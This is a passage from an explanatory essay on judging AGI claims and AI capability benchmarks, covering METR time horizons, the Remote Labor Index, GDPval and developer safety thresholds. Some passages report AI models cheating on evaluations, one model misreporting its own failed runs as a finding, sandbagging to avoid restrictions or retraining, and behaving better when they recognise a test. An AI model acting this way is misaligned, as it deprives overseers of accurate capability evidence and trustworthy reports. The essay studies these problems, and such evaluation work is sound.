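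Outside that exchange, the standard for AGI has risen. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious. In the 1990s, when colleagues thought such talk was crazy, Goertzel and a few others used the idea of general intelligence to revive the old ambition of building thinking machines. Goertzel and the others expected machines to pass the human level eventually but saw nothing special about that level. A 1990s researcher would probably have been quicker than many of today's critics to call Astra AGI.

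In September the claimants moved the bar in the other direction. Brockman did not show that Astra met OpenAI's definition of AGI, and Huang did not show that it met his own benchmark. Nor did they propose an easier standard, which critics could at least have examined. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI has nothing to lose by using it. Musser sees a reversal across the field. Researchers used to redraw the line between people and machines after each advance to keep the two apart, but the leading companies are now trying to erase it.

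### Why vagueness matters more now

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has argued that vagueness about a target matters more as the target gets close. A driver leaving Edinburgh for London doesn't need to know whether "London" means the financial district or everything inside the ring motorway, because the road is the same for hours. Near the end, one passenger can truthfully say they have arrived while another says there is an hour to go.

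In 2019, language models were not AGI under any of the definitions. They could not do most paid work, match an educated adult or write a prize-winning book, so nobody had to choose between the definitions. By September 2026, a system could be AGI under Agüera y Arcas's definition and clearly not AGI under OpenAI's own, while its status under DeepMind's was uncertain.

This happened with OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, the parties agreed that its rights would cover only technology that fell short of AGI, and that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. AGI seemed far away, so neither side had much reason to argue about what the word meant. As the models improved, a great deal of money came to depend on it, because OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by denying it.

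According to press reports in late 2024, a later agreement set a measurable test for AGI, which would count as achieved when OpenAI had systems capable of earning at least $100 billion in profit. Profit is a very poor measure of intelligence. Nvidia took in $96 billion of revenue in a single quarter of 2026 by selling chips, as Roytburg reports. A company could reach the $100 billion figure with a narrow product that sold well, or miss it with a general system that it gave away.

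In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This took the decision away from the party that would profit from it, but the experts would still have needed a definition of AGI. By Astra's launch the contract no longer depended on AGI, as Brockman told reporters when they asked whether he was making a formal declaration.

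## From exam questions to paid work

OpenAI's definition of AGI by economically valuable work resembles an earlier proposal by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. In 2005 he argued that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs that people do for pay. He proposed to measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably, and called this the employment test. In his lecture slides, Nilsson puts it next to the Turing test and lists sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, and maid and housekeeping cleaner.

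This test leaves out very little of what it takes to do a job, because the task is the job itself. But it is hard to run, because an employer would have to give the machine real accounts, customers and colleagues, wait months for a result, and accept its mistakes. In 2005 every AI system would also have scored about zero, so the test could not have separated a promising system from a hopeless one.

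Exams are much cheaper and quicker. A language model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, and a program can mark most of the answers. Davis, who helped design the Winograd challenge, notes in a chapter for the OECD that researchers have also carefully studied and validated human tests, though only for use on people.

A mark on separate questions can also make a job look easier than it is. Suppose a day's work has 20 steps, and a system gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. An examiner who marked the steps separately would award 95 percent, but the chance of a faultless day is

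0.95²⁰ = 36%

People make mistakes too. They get through the day by noticing and fixing them, which few exams test.

### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Once leading models were scoring near the maximum on older exams, some researchers wrote harder ones. Phan and colleagues (2025) collected the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* from about a thousand specialists, mostly academics, and offered $500,000 in prizes. Each question had to have one definite answer, either multiple-choice or a few words long. The organisers first tested every question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Human experts reviewed the rest, and 2,500 questions made it into the exam. An AI model marks each answer by comparing it with the official one.

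The best model scored 8 percent on the full set in early 2025. The questions were chosen partly because models of that generation failed them, so a very low score was almost guaranteed and is not a good measure of those models' knowledge. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 had tools such as web search, but they probably explain only a small part of the rise. The earlier Fable 5 scored 59.0 percent without tools (Labellerr, *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*) and 63.8 percent with them (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

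Nobody gave the whole exam to a group of people, so it has no human baseline. A specialist would probably answer few questions outside her field, and 74 percent is surely more than any one person could score. Some of the official answers are also unreliable. In 2025 the research lab FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29 percent of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The makers have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent in October 2026.

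Phan and colleagues claimed less for their exam than its title suggests. They wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently.

FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, comes closer to research. Problems in its hardest level, Tier 4, can take a professional mathematician weeks. Each has an answer that a program can check and that is very hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on this level. OpenAI paid for much of the original test and had access to many of the problems, so critics have reason to worry about contamination.

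Work outside the exam largely answers that worry. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. The proof could not have been in the training data, because it did not yet exist. FrontierMath therefore seems to predict performance well on similar mathematical work, where somebody has stated the problem and a proof can be checked, but it does not test whether a model would choose a problem worth solving.

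### GDPval's office tasks

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test models on documents that people produce at work. Its researchers picked 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Each task comes with instructions and often reference files, and the professional who wrote it also supplied a finished version.

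Other professionals from the same occupation see the two versions without being told which is the model's, and say which is better or call it a tie. GDPval therefore compares the model directly with a competent person on the same task, which Humanity's Last Exam does not do. It also tests layout, tone and judgement about what to include, which a short answer can't show. But the model gets all of its instructions at once, and doesn't have to find out what the client really wants or revise the document after a complaint.

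At the launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2. The break-even point for such a figure depends on the ties. If t is the share of ties, and the model wins exactly as often as it loses, then

wins + ties = (1 + t) / 2

With 20 percent ties, a model that is only as good as the professionals would score 60 percent. A score just above 50 percent could therefore mean that the model loses more often than it wins.

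Hiring professionals to judge every new model is expensive, and many recent figures come from a cheaper variant called GDPval-AA. In this version an AI grader compares models with one another, and the results become ratings like those of chess players. Labellerr gives 1932 for Fable 5 in June 2026, 1890 for Opus 4.8 and 1769 for GPT-5.5. On the usual chess scale, the chance that a model with a lead of d points wins a comparison is

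P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so Fable 5 should beat GPT-5.5 about 72 percent of the time and Opus 4.8 about 56 percent. These ratings are useful to someone choosing between models. They are no help in deciding whether to replace a person, because the professional has dropped out of the comparison.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, converts test results into an easily understood unit, the time a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* outlines the procedure, which is to estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit a curve that relates this time to an AI agent's chance of success.

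emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes how the original study of 2025 obtained the human times. METR paid people extra for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Twelve language models then tried the same tasks with no time limit.

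For each model, METR fits a logistic curve. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task, b determines how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the 50 percent time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket equals 2 and the chance of success is one half. The fitting procedure chooses the h and b that make the model's actual record of successes and failures most probable.

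Take an invented model with a horizon of two hours and b = 1.

| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model fails half of all two-hour tasks. An employer who needs it to succeed four times out of five can only give it tasks of up to half an hour. The horizon doesn't describe how long the model itself works, which may be a few minutes.

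GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes and o3 nearly two hours, and in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that horizons doubled around every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or roughly tripled each year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months, which would multiply horizons by eight a year.

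The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in the human times to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. They also rose by 28 to 47 percent when the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed.

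A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

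Meanwhile, METR has been running short of tasks long enough to test the newest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of at least eight hours and estimated how long the others would take. Cheating made the horizon even harder to measure when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted its cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

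In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks need judgement, and a developer can't easily train a model on them because no program can check the result. The original horizons came largely from software tasks with automatic scoring, so they leave out the kind of work the models are worst at.

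### The Remote Labor Index

The closest of these tests to Nilsson's is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from 240 projects in 23 fields that somebody had already paid a freelancer to do. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. They had taken freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

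An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. In one project, the client wants an existing engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different cut, with a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Another client supplies only a voice recording and wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, judging by what a paying client would accept. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they find the AI's work at least as good.

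When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Fable 5. The first figure for Fable 5, 16.1 percent, covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the evaluation. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

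Not all of that rise came from better models. For the 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent to criticise the work until it accepted the work or the money ran out. These changes make the new scores a more accurate measure of what the models can do. But the center did not publish scores for the older models under the new setup, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the setup.

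The human standard is also higher than it looks, because a score of 100 percent would match 358 freelancers, each working in their own specialty. An architect who can't animate or compose music would fail most of the projects, so 41.3 percent is probably more than any one person would score. But a client can hire a different specialist for each job, so for that client the specialists are the right comparison.

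At the earlier scores, using an agent would also have been a poor bargain. If a client ran Fable 5 on every project and spent the full $150 each time, the cost per usable result would be

$150 / 0.158 = $949

which is more than the average freelancer charged, even before anyone checked the work. The same budget with a success rate of 41.3 percent would bring the cost down to $363. Fable 5.2's actual cost may well be higher, since its best scores need high effort, and LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) calls the model very expensive at that setting and less effective at lower ones.

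The index also shows that a time horizon doesn't apply to every kind of work. On these projects, the models' success rate did not fall as the time a person would need increased, and if anything it rose slightly. The models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The logistic curve works only where longer tasks are also harder for the machine, so a model with a 12-hour horizon on software can't be expected to do half of all 12-hour jobs.

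### One model on several tests

The widest gap in Astra's results is between its near-perfect score on research mathematics and its 21 percent on freelance projects. Staff at Epoch AI tested Astra and five other models on 11 tasks from their own work, including designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards that apply to a human employee, and Astra's work met 65 percent of the items on their marking schemes.

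| Test | What the score counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Problems answered correctly | 97.6% |
| Epoch's office tasks | Requirements met | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Questions answered correctly | 57.2% |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole projects of professional quality | About 21% |

Despite the 65 percent, Hong and colleagues say every one of those tasks would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a human had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. The follow-up *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reached the same verdict on six newer models, none of which met the employee standard.

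These gaps are another reason not to generalise from a model's exam score as one might from a person's. The size of the gap between FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index is much less informative, because the two scales have nothing in common. In a simple model of testing, the chance of passing an item depends on the test-taker's ability θ and the item's difficulty d:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

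A system with θ = 0 would score 97.6 percent on a test with d = −3.7 and 21 percent on one with d = 1.3. One level of ability can therefore produce both of Astra's scores if the second test is hard enough for Astra. The gap alone doesn't prove that Astra has one ability and lacks another, and it doesn't show that Astra is four or five times as good at mathematics as at freelance work.

Scores on different tests can't be compared directly, but the order in which models rank on each test can. Fable 5 scored higher than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam (63.8 percent to 57.2) but lower on the Remote Labor Index, which measures paid work (15.8 to about 21). Astra also ranked above Fable 5 on FrontierMath Tier 4, where Fable 5 scored 87.8. Two models are far too few to show which exam better predicts performance on paid work, and the two Remote Labor Index results may come from different set-ups.

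Epoch AI has also put many benchmarks on one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores a record 170 on this scale in mathematics, but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. These scores are better evidence of uneven ability than any two raw percentages. But the scale contains only benchmarks, so it can't show how either score relates to performance in a job.

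Forecasts offer a rougher check on that relation. At the start of 2025, a survey asked 421 people to predict benchmark scores and real-world effects for the end of the year. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They forecast $16 billion for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the result was $30.4 billion. They predicted the exam score accurately but still underestimated the consequences.

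### Checking the scores against use

The best-known field test of AI at work is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects that they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. With AI they took 19 percent longer, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them about 20 percent.

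At that time the best models had horizons of around an hour and were doing very well on coding benchmarks. The trial instead measured how much a tool helps an expert who already knows the code, so it does not prove those scores wrong. It does show that a model can score well on software tasks without saving an expert any time, and that users can't reliably tell whether a tool saves them time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. A more serious problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. Because the trial had lost the tasks on which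 AI probably helped most, METR thought the true time saving was likely to be larger and began changing the design.

METR's August 2025 study of code quality suggests one reason why good benchmark scores helped so little that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from the same kind of project, and its code passed the automatic tests on 38 percent of them, but none of it was ready to add to the project without further work. The code did its main job but often lacked documentation or proper tests, or was badly written.

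A larger study followed in March 2026, using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming problems. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review almost 300 pieces of AI-written code. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that had passed the benchmark's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

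The maintainers were not perfectly consistent, accepting only 68 percent of the human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and METR allowed for this in its estimate. Unlike a human contributor, the AI also had no chance to respond to their comments. The models may therefore have been capable of writing acceptable code. But the result does show that passing the tests is a lower bar than being fit to use, and a benchmark score measures only whether code passes the tests.

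More recent evidence comes from inside AI companies. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with benchmark-based estimates for the same models. For the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

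Those ratios are less certain than they look. Naam extrapolated the estimates from another index rather than taking them from METR's own measurements of these models. Staff also choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may give it the awkward ones or keep those for themselves. But even if the true ratio were a third of Naam's, someone who planned a project around the benchmark figure would be badly disappointed.

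AI may still have a considerable effect on work in 2026. Newsroom America mentions a November METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A team can gain a lot from agents that fail half the time if its members know which tasks to give them and can check the results quickly.

### Objections to tests based on work

The choice of which work to include can decide a benchmark's result. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that GDPval is wrong to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few valuable ones. GDPx has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to follow the most advanced models, but GDPval's method is better for estimating how much of the economy AI can automate, because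 that estimate needs the ordinary fields as well.

Choosing which tasks to include in a test can also hide progress. Hong and colleagues removed a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task kept the test useful for comparing models but also kept the score further from 100 percent. In Nilsson's fraction, the charts would have counted as work that machines had taken over.

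All four main tests leave out all of his cleaner's work and most of his receptionist's. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. Defenders can fairly reply that the Remote Labor Index is meant to measure only remote work. But it is a mistake to read 41.3 percent of freelance projects as 41.3 percent of jobs.

Critics also object that human graders are subjective. In GDPval two experts agreed on about 71 percent of comparisons. If there were no ties, and each expert gave the wrong verdict with probability q, independently of the other, then

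(1 − q)² + q² = 0.71

which gives a q of about 18 percent. A model that deserved to win 90 percent of its comparisons would then appear to win only

0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 76%

and one that deserved 20 percent would appear to win 31. Such errors pull every score towards 50 percent, and adding more tasks does not correct this. Having several experts judge each task does. Real clients disagree about quality too, so a test with perfectly objective marking would probably leave out part of what they pay for.

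Clean instructions are harder to defend, because they make a test less like real work. Epoch AI notes that even RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning research, has neat tasks with quick feedback, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. In GDPval, a model doesn't have to discover which file is out of date or which colleague to ask. When OpenAI's researchers removed much of the context from the instructions, GPT-5 did worse. Test designers can therefore measure the effect of incomplete instructions, but a task with too little information may be impossible to grade fairly, because two competent people could reasonably deliver different things.

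Exams remain so common because testing AI on paid work is expensive. At $150 a project, a full run of the Remote Labor Index could cost $36,000 for the agent alone, and people then have to open and judge 240 sets of files. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated on older models. The AI judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent and Opus 4.8 at 18.8 percent, while human evaluators scored them at 6.3 and 8.3 percent.

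For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, which current agents do poorly. Even so, the AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A developer could reasonably use it to compare two versions of an agent, but would still need people to find out how many clients would pay for the work.

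## Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks

The developer of an AI agent has to know both whether it can do the job a client hires it for and whether it can do serious harm. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must strengthen their safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks have since become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

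### Which capabilities decide the safeguards

The thresholds mostly concern four things a model might do: automate AI research, carry out serious cyberattacks, help someone make a biological weapon, or act against its developer's wishes. They seldom include general intelligence because a developer couldn't tell from it what to guard against. A model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen needs filters on biology questions, while one that could break into networks needs isolated computers and close monitoring. Models' abilities are also uneven, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on mathematics and freelance work suggest, so a model could be dangerous in one field and mediocre in most others. OpenAI and its critics would also have disagreed in September 2026 about whether a rule that took effect "at AGI" applied.

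Automating AI research comes closest to general intelligence, since a researcher has to write code, plan experiments and judge which ideas are worth trying. Developers single it out because a model that speeds up AI development could leave them less time to test for every other danger.

Developers do not all track the same dangers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as areas for which the company is still developing threat models and tests. According to frontierrisk in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google has merged misalignment and machine-learning research into one domain. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats.

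OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". The framework requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before deploying it. For a Critical model, OpenAI must do so during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

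OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack. The model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or invent and carry out whole new strategies for "cyberattacks against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal".

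Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" target must be, because neither condition is a score. Testing a model on real power stations would be unsafe, so evaluators use simulated networks and collections of hacking problems as a stand-in for the threshold, just as researchers use hours without food as one for a rat's hunger.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says they are meant to identify threats that warrant "the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies", and relies on early-warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching a threshold. In April 2026 the company added a new kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains.

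Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research. Under an earlier version of its policy, the threshold depended on whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. By August 2026 the company was asking how much faster AI made its research as a whole, which no exam measures. It said publicly that AI had sped up the work significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2".

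### Evidence from a failed test

Developers often use these as rule-out tests, taking a model's failure as evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability. A developer who decides against safeguards on this basis makes a mistake if the model failed despite having the capability. This is the reverse of the risk in claiming that a machine is intelligent because it passed a test, since an incapable system might also pass.

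The earlier example of 1,000 systems showed how training toward a test can make a pass nearly worthless. A similar calculation works for a failure. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. Models without it fail the test 95 percent of the time, and models with it fail 10 percent of the time. If the new model fails,

P(capable | fail) = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 4%

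Now suppose that capable models fail half the time, perhaps because the testers gave them poor tools:

P(capable | fail) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 18%

The developer sees the same result in both cases, but the remaining risk is more than four times as high in the second. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how often capable models fail the test, because measuring this would require a set of models already known to be dangerous.

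Whether 4 percent is low enough depends on the stakes. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected costs 20 times as much as needlessly protecting a harmless one, safeguards are worthwhile when the probability p of danger satisfies

20 × p > 1 − p

which means any p above 4.8 percent. The developer could then do without extra safeguards at 4 percent but not at 18. If the ratio is 1,000, which might be more realistic for a biological weapon, the limit drops to 0.1 percent and neither failure is reassuring enough.

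Making the test hard enough that every incapable model failed would barely reduce the 18 percent risk. To get the risk down to 1 percent, the developer has to make sure that capable models fail no more than about 2 percent of the time. A good rule-out test is therefore fairly easy and covers something that any model with the dangerous capability could surely do. It stops being useful once harmless models can pass it too.

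### Why a capable model might fail

Weak elicitation is one reason a test can understate a model's capability. With the wrong prompt or settings, GPT-4.5 seemed poor at passing for a person and GPT-5.6 Sol seemed poor at the ARC games. An attacker who spends months building tools around a model may get more out of it than testers did in a week. Yet METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on elicitation in only seven of the developers' policies it compared, and provisions on accountability in 12.

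A model may also fail on purpose. OpenAI defines sandbagging as "intentionally underperforming", and a model might do this if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions or retraining. People taking an exam almost always want to pass, so psychologists seldom had to worry about deliberate failure.

Models can also sometimes recognise a test, for example because the fictional company has no real customers or the task is unusually tidy. Recognising a test doesn't in itself make a model less able, but the model may behave better than it would in real use. This problem is most serious for the fourth danger, acting against the developer's wishes, because a test of it has to show what a model would choose to do as well as what it can do.

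A second test helps only if it would miss a capable model for different reasons than the first. If capable models fail each of two independent tests half the time, a model that fails both has an 11 percent chance of being capable, down from 18 percent. But a model that deliberately underperforms on one test will probably do so on the other, and weak tools will hold it back on both. A dozen failures with the same cause are only slightly better evidence than one failure that a model is incapable.

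Testers can look for these causes directly. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning before the model's release in 2025. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. The review works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour, and the checklist depends on honest and well-informed answers.

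When it is unclear whether a model has really failed a capability test, the safest response is to act as though it had passed. OpenAI did roughly this on 7 August 2026, a month before it launched GPT-6 Astra. Early tests and expert assessments had not established that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold, but OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule this out. It restricted the model's network access, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions, and paused internal projects that did not yet meet the stricter security rules.

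### AI research after the tests saturate

An automated test of AI research typically gives a model a small, well-defined problem, such as making a training program run faster, and scores the result. While models failed these tests, developers could reasonably argue that the models were far from automating a laboratory. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic's best tests of this kind had saturated by August 2026, so developers could no longer use them as evidence that a model was incapable of automating research. But passing every test is not good evidence that a model can do research by itself, because it might only be good at small problems with quick feedback.

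Anthropic relied partly on its own staff's judgment. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document published with the model in February 2026, reports a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic had used a similar survey for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

Such a survey covers things that automated tests leave out, such as whether a model understands what a team is trying to achieve. But employees may be reluctant to give an answer that would slow down their company. They can also misjudge a tool they use every day, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

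Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. That spring, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR could reach this conclusion without believing the model was dangerous, because a developer making a rule-out argument has to show that the danger is absent.

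Usage data is harder to dismiss as opinion. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work that month, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude "led" work when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. But the estimate depends partly on Claude's own ratings, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes, so it could be distorted if Claude misjudges its work.

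OpenAI has defined one of its goals as a job, an "automated research intern". In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), it said it had achieved this goal, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. "Under human direction" is an important qualification, because Fortune (2026) reported at the time that more than half of the successful tasks on which agents worked for four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

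OpenAI's November follow-up counted only work done without intervention. It found that success on tasks that take a person two to four hours had doubled to 46 percent. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. If a person had to take over every failed task, an "intern" with these success rates would still hand back most of a day's work.

The rise may also overstate how much the models improved, because researchers changed what they delegated. Imagine that agents succeed on 60 percent of easy tasks and 7 percent of hard ones, and never get any better. If easy tasks made up 30 percent of the work in March and 74 percent in October, the success rate would be

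March: 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.07 = 23%

October: 0.74 × 0.60 + 0.26 × 0.07 = 46%

A shift that large is unlikely, and OpenAI's models improved between March and October, so better delegation probably explains only part of the rise. OpenAI could settle the question by giving the old and new models the same tasks.

In the same report's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. OpenAI's agents also ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, but this includes time when agents were busy without making progress. In interviews, researchers still complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the survey sampled, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had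 helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

None of this looks like the "superhuman research-scientist" in OpenAI's definition of its red line for self-improvement. The same evidence is weaker against a large speed-up, since agents that often fail can still save a team a lot of time. Time horizons and Remote Labor Index scores have the same limitation, because they measure how much an agent can finish alone, while a laboratory's pace depends on what people and agents finish together.

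### The Zero Energy cyberattack test

Evaluators of cyberattack capability can still build a harder test when models pass the old one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI reports that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

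AISI then worked with the security company SpecterOps for five months to design, build and secure a much harder range, Zero Energy. It represents a firm that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate weak path for models to find.

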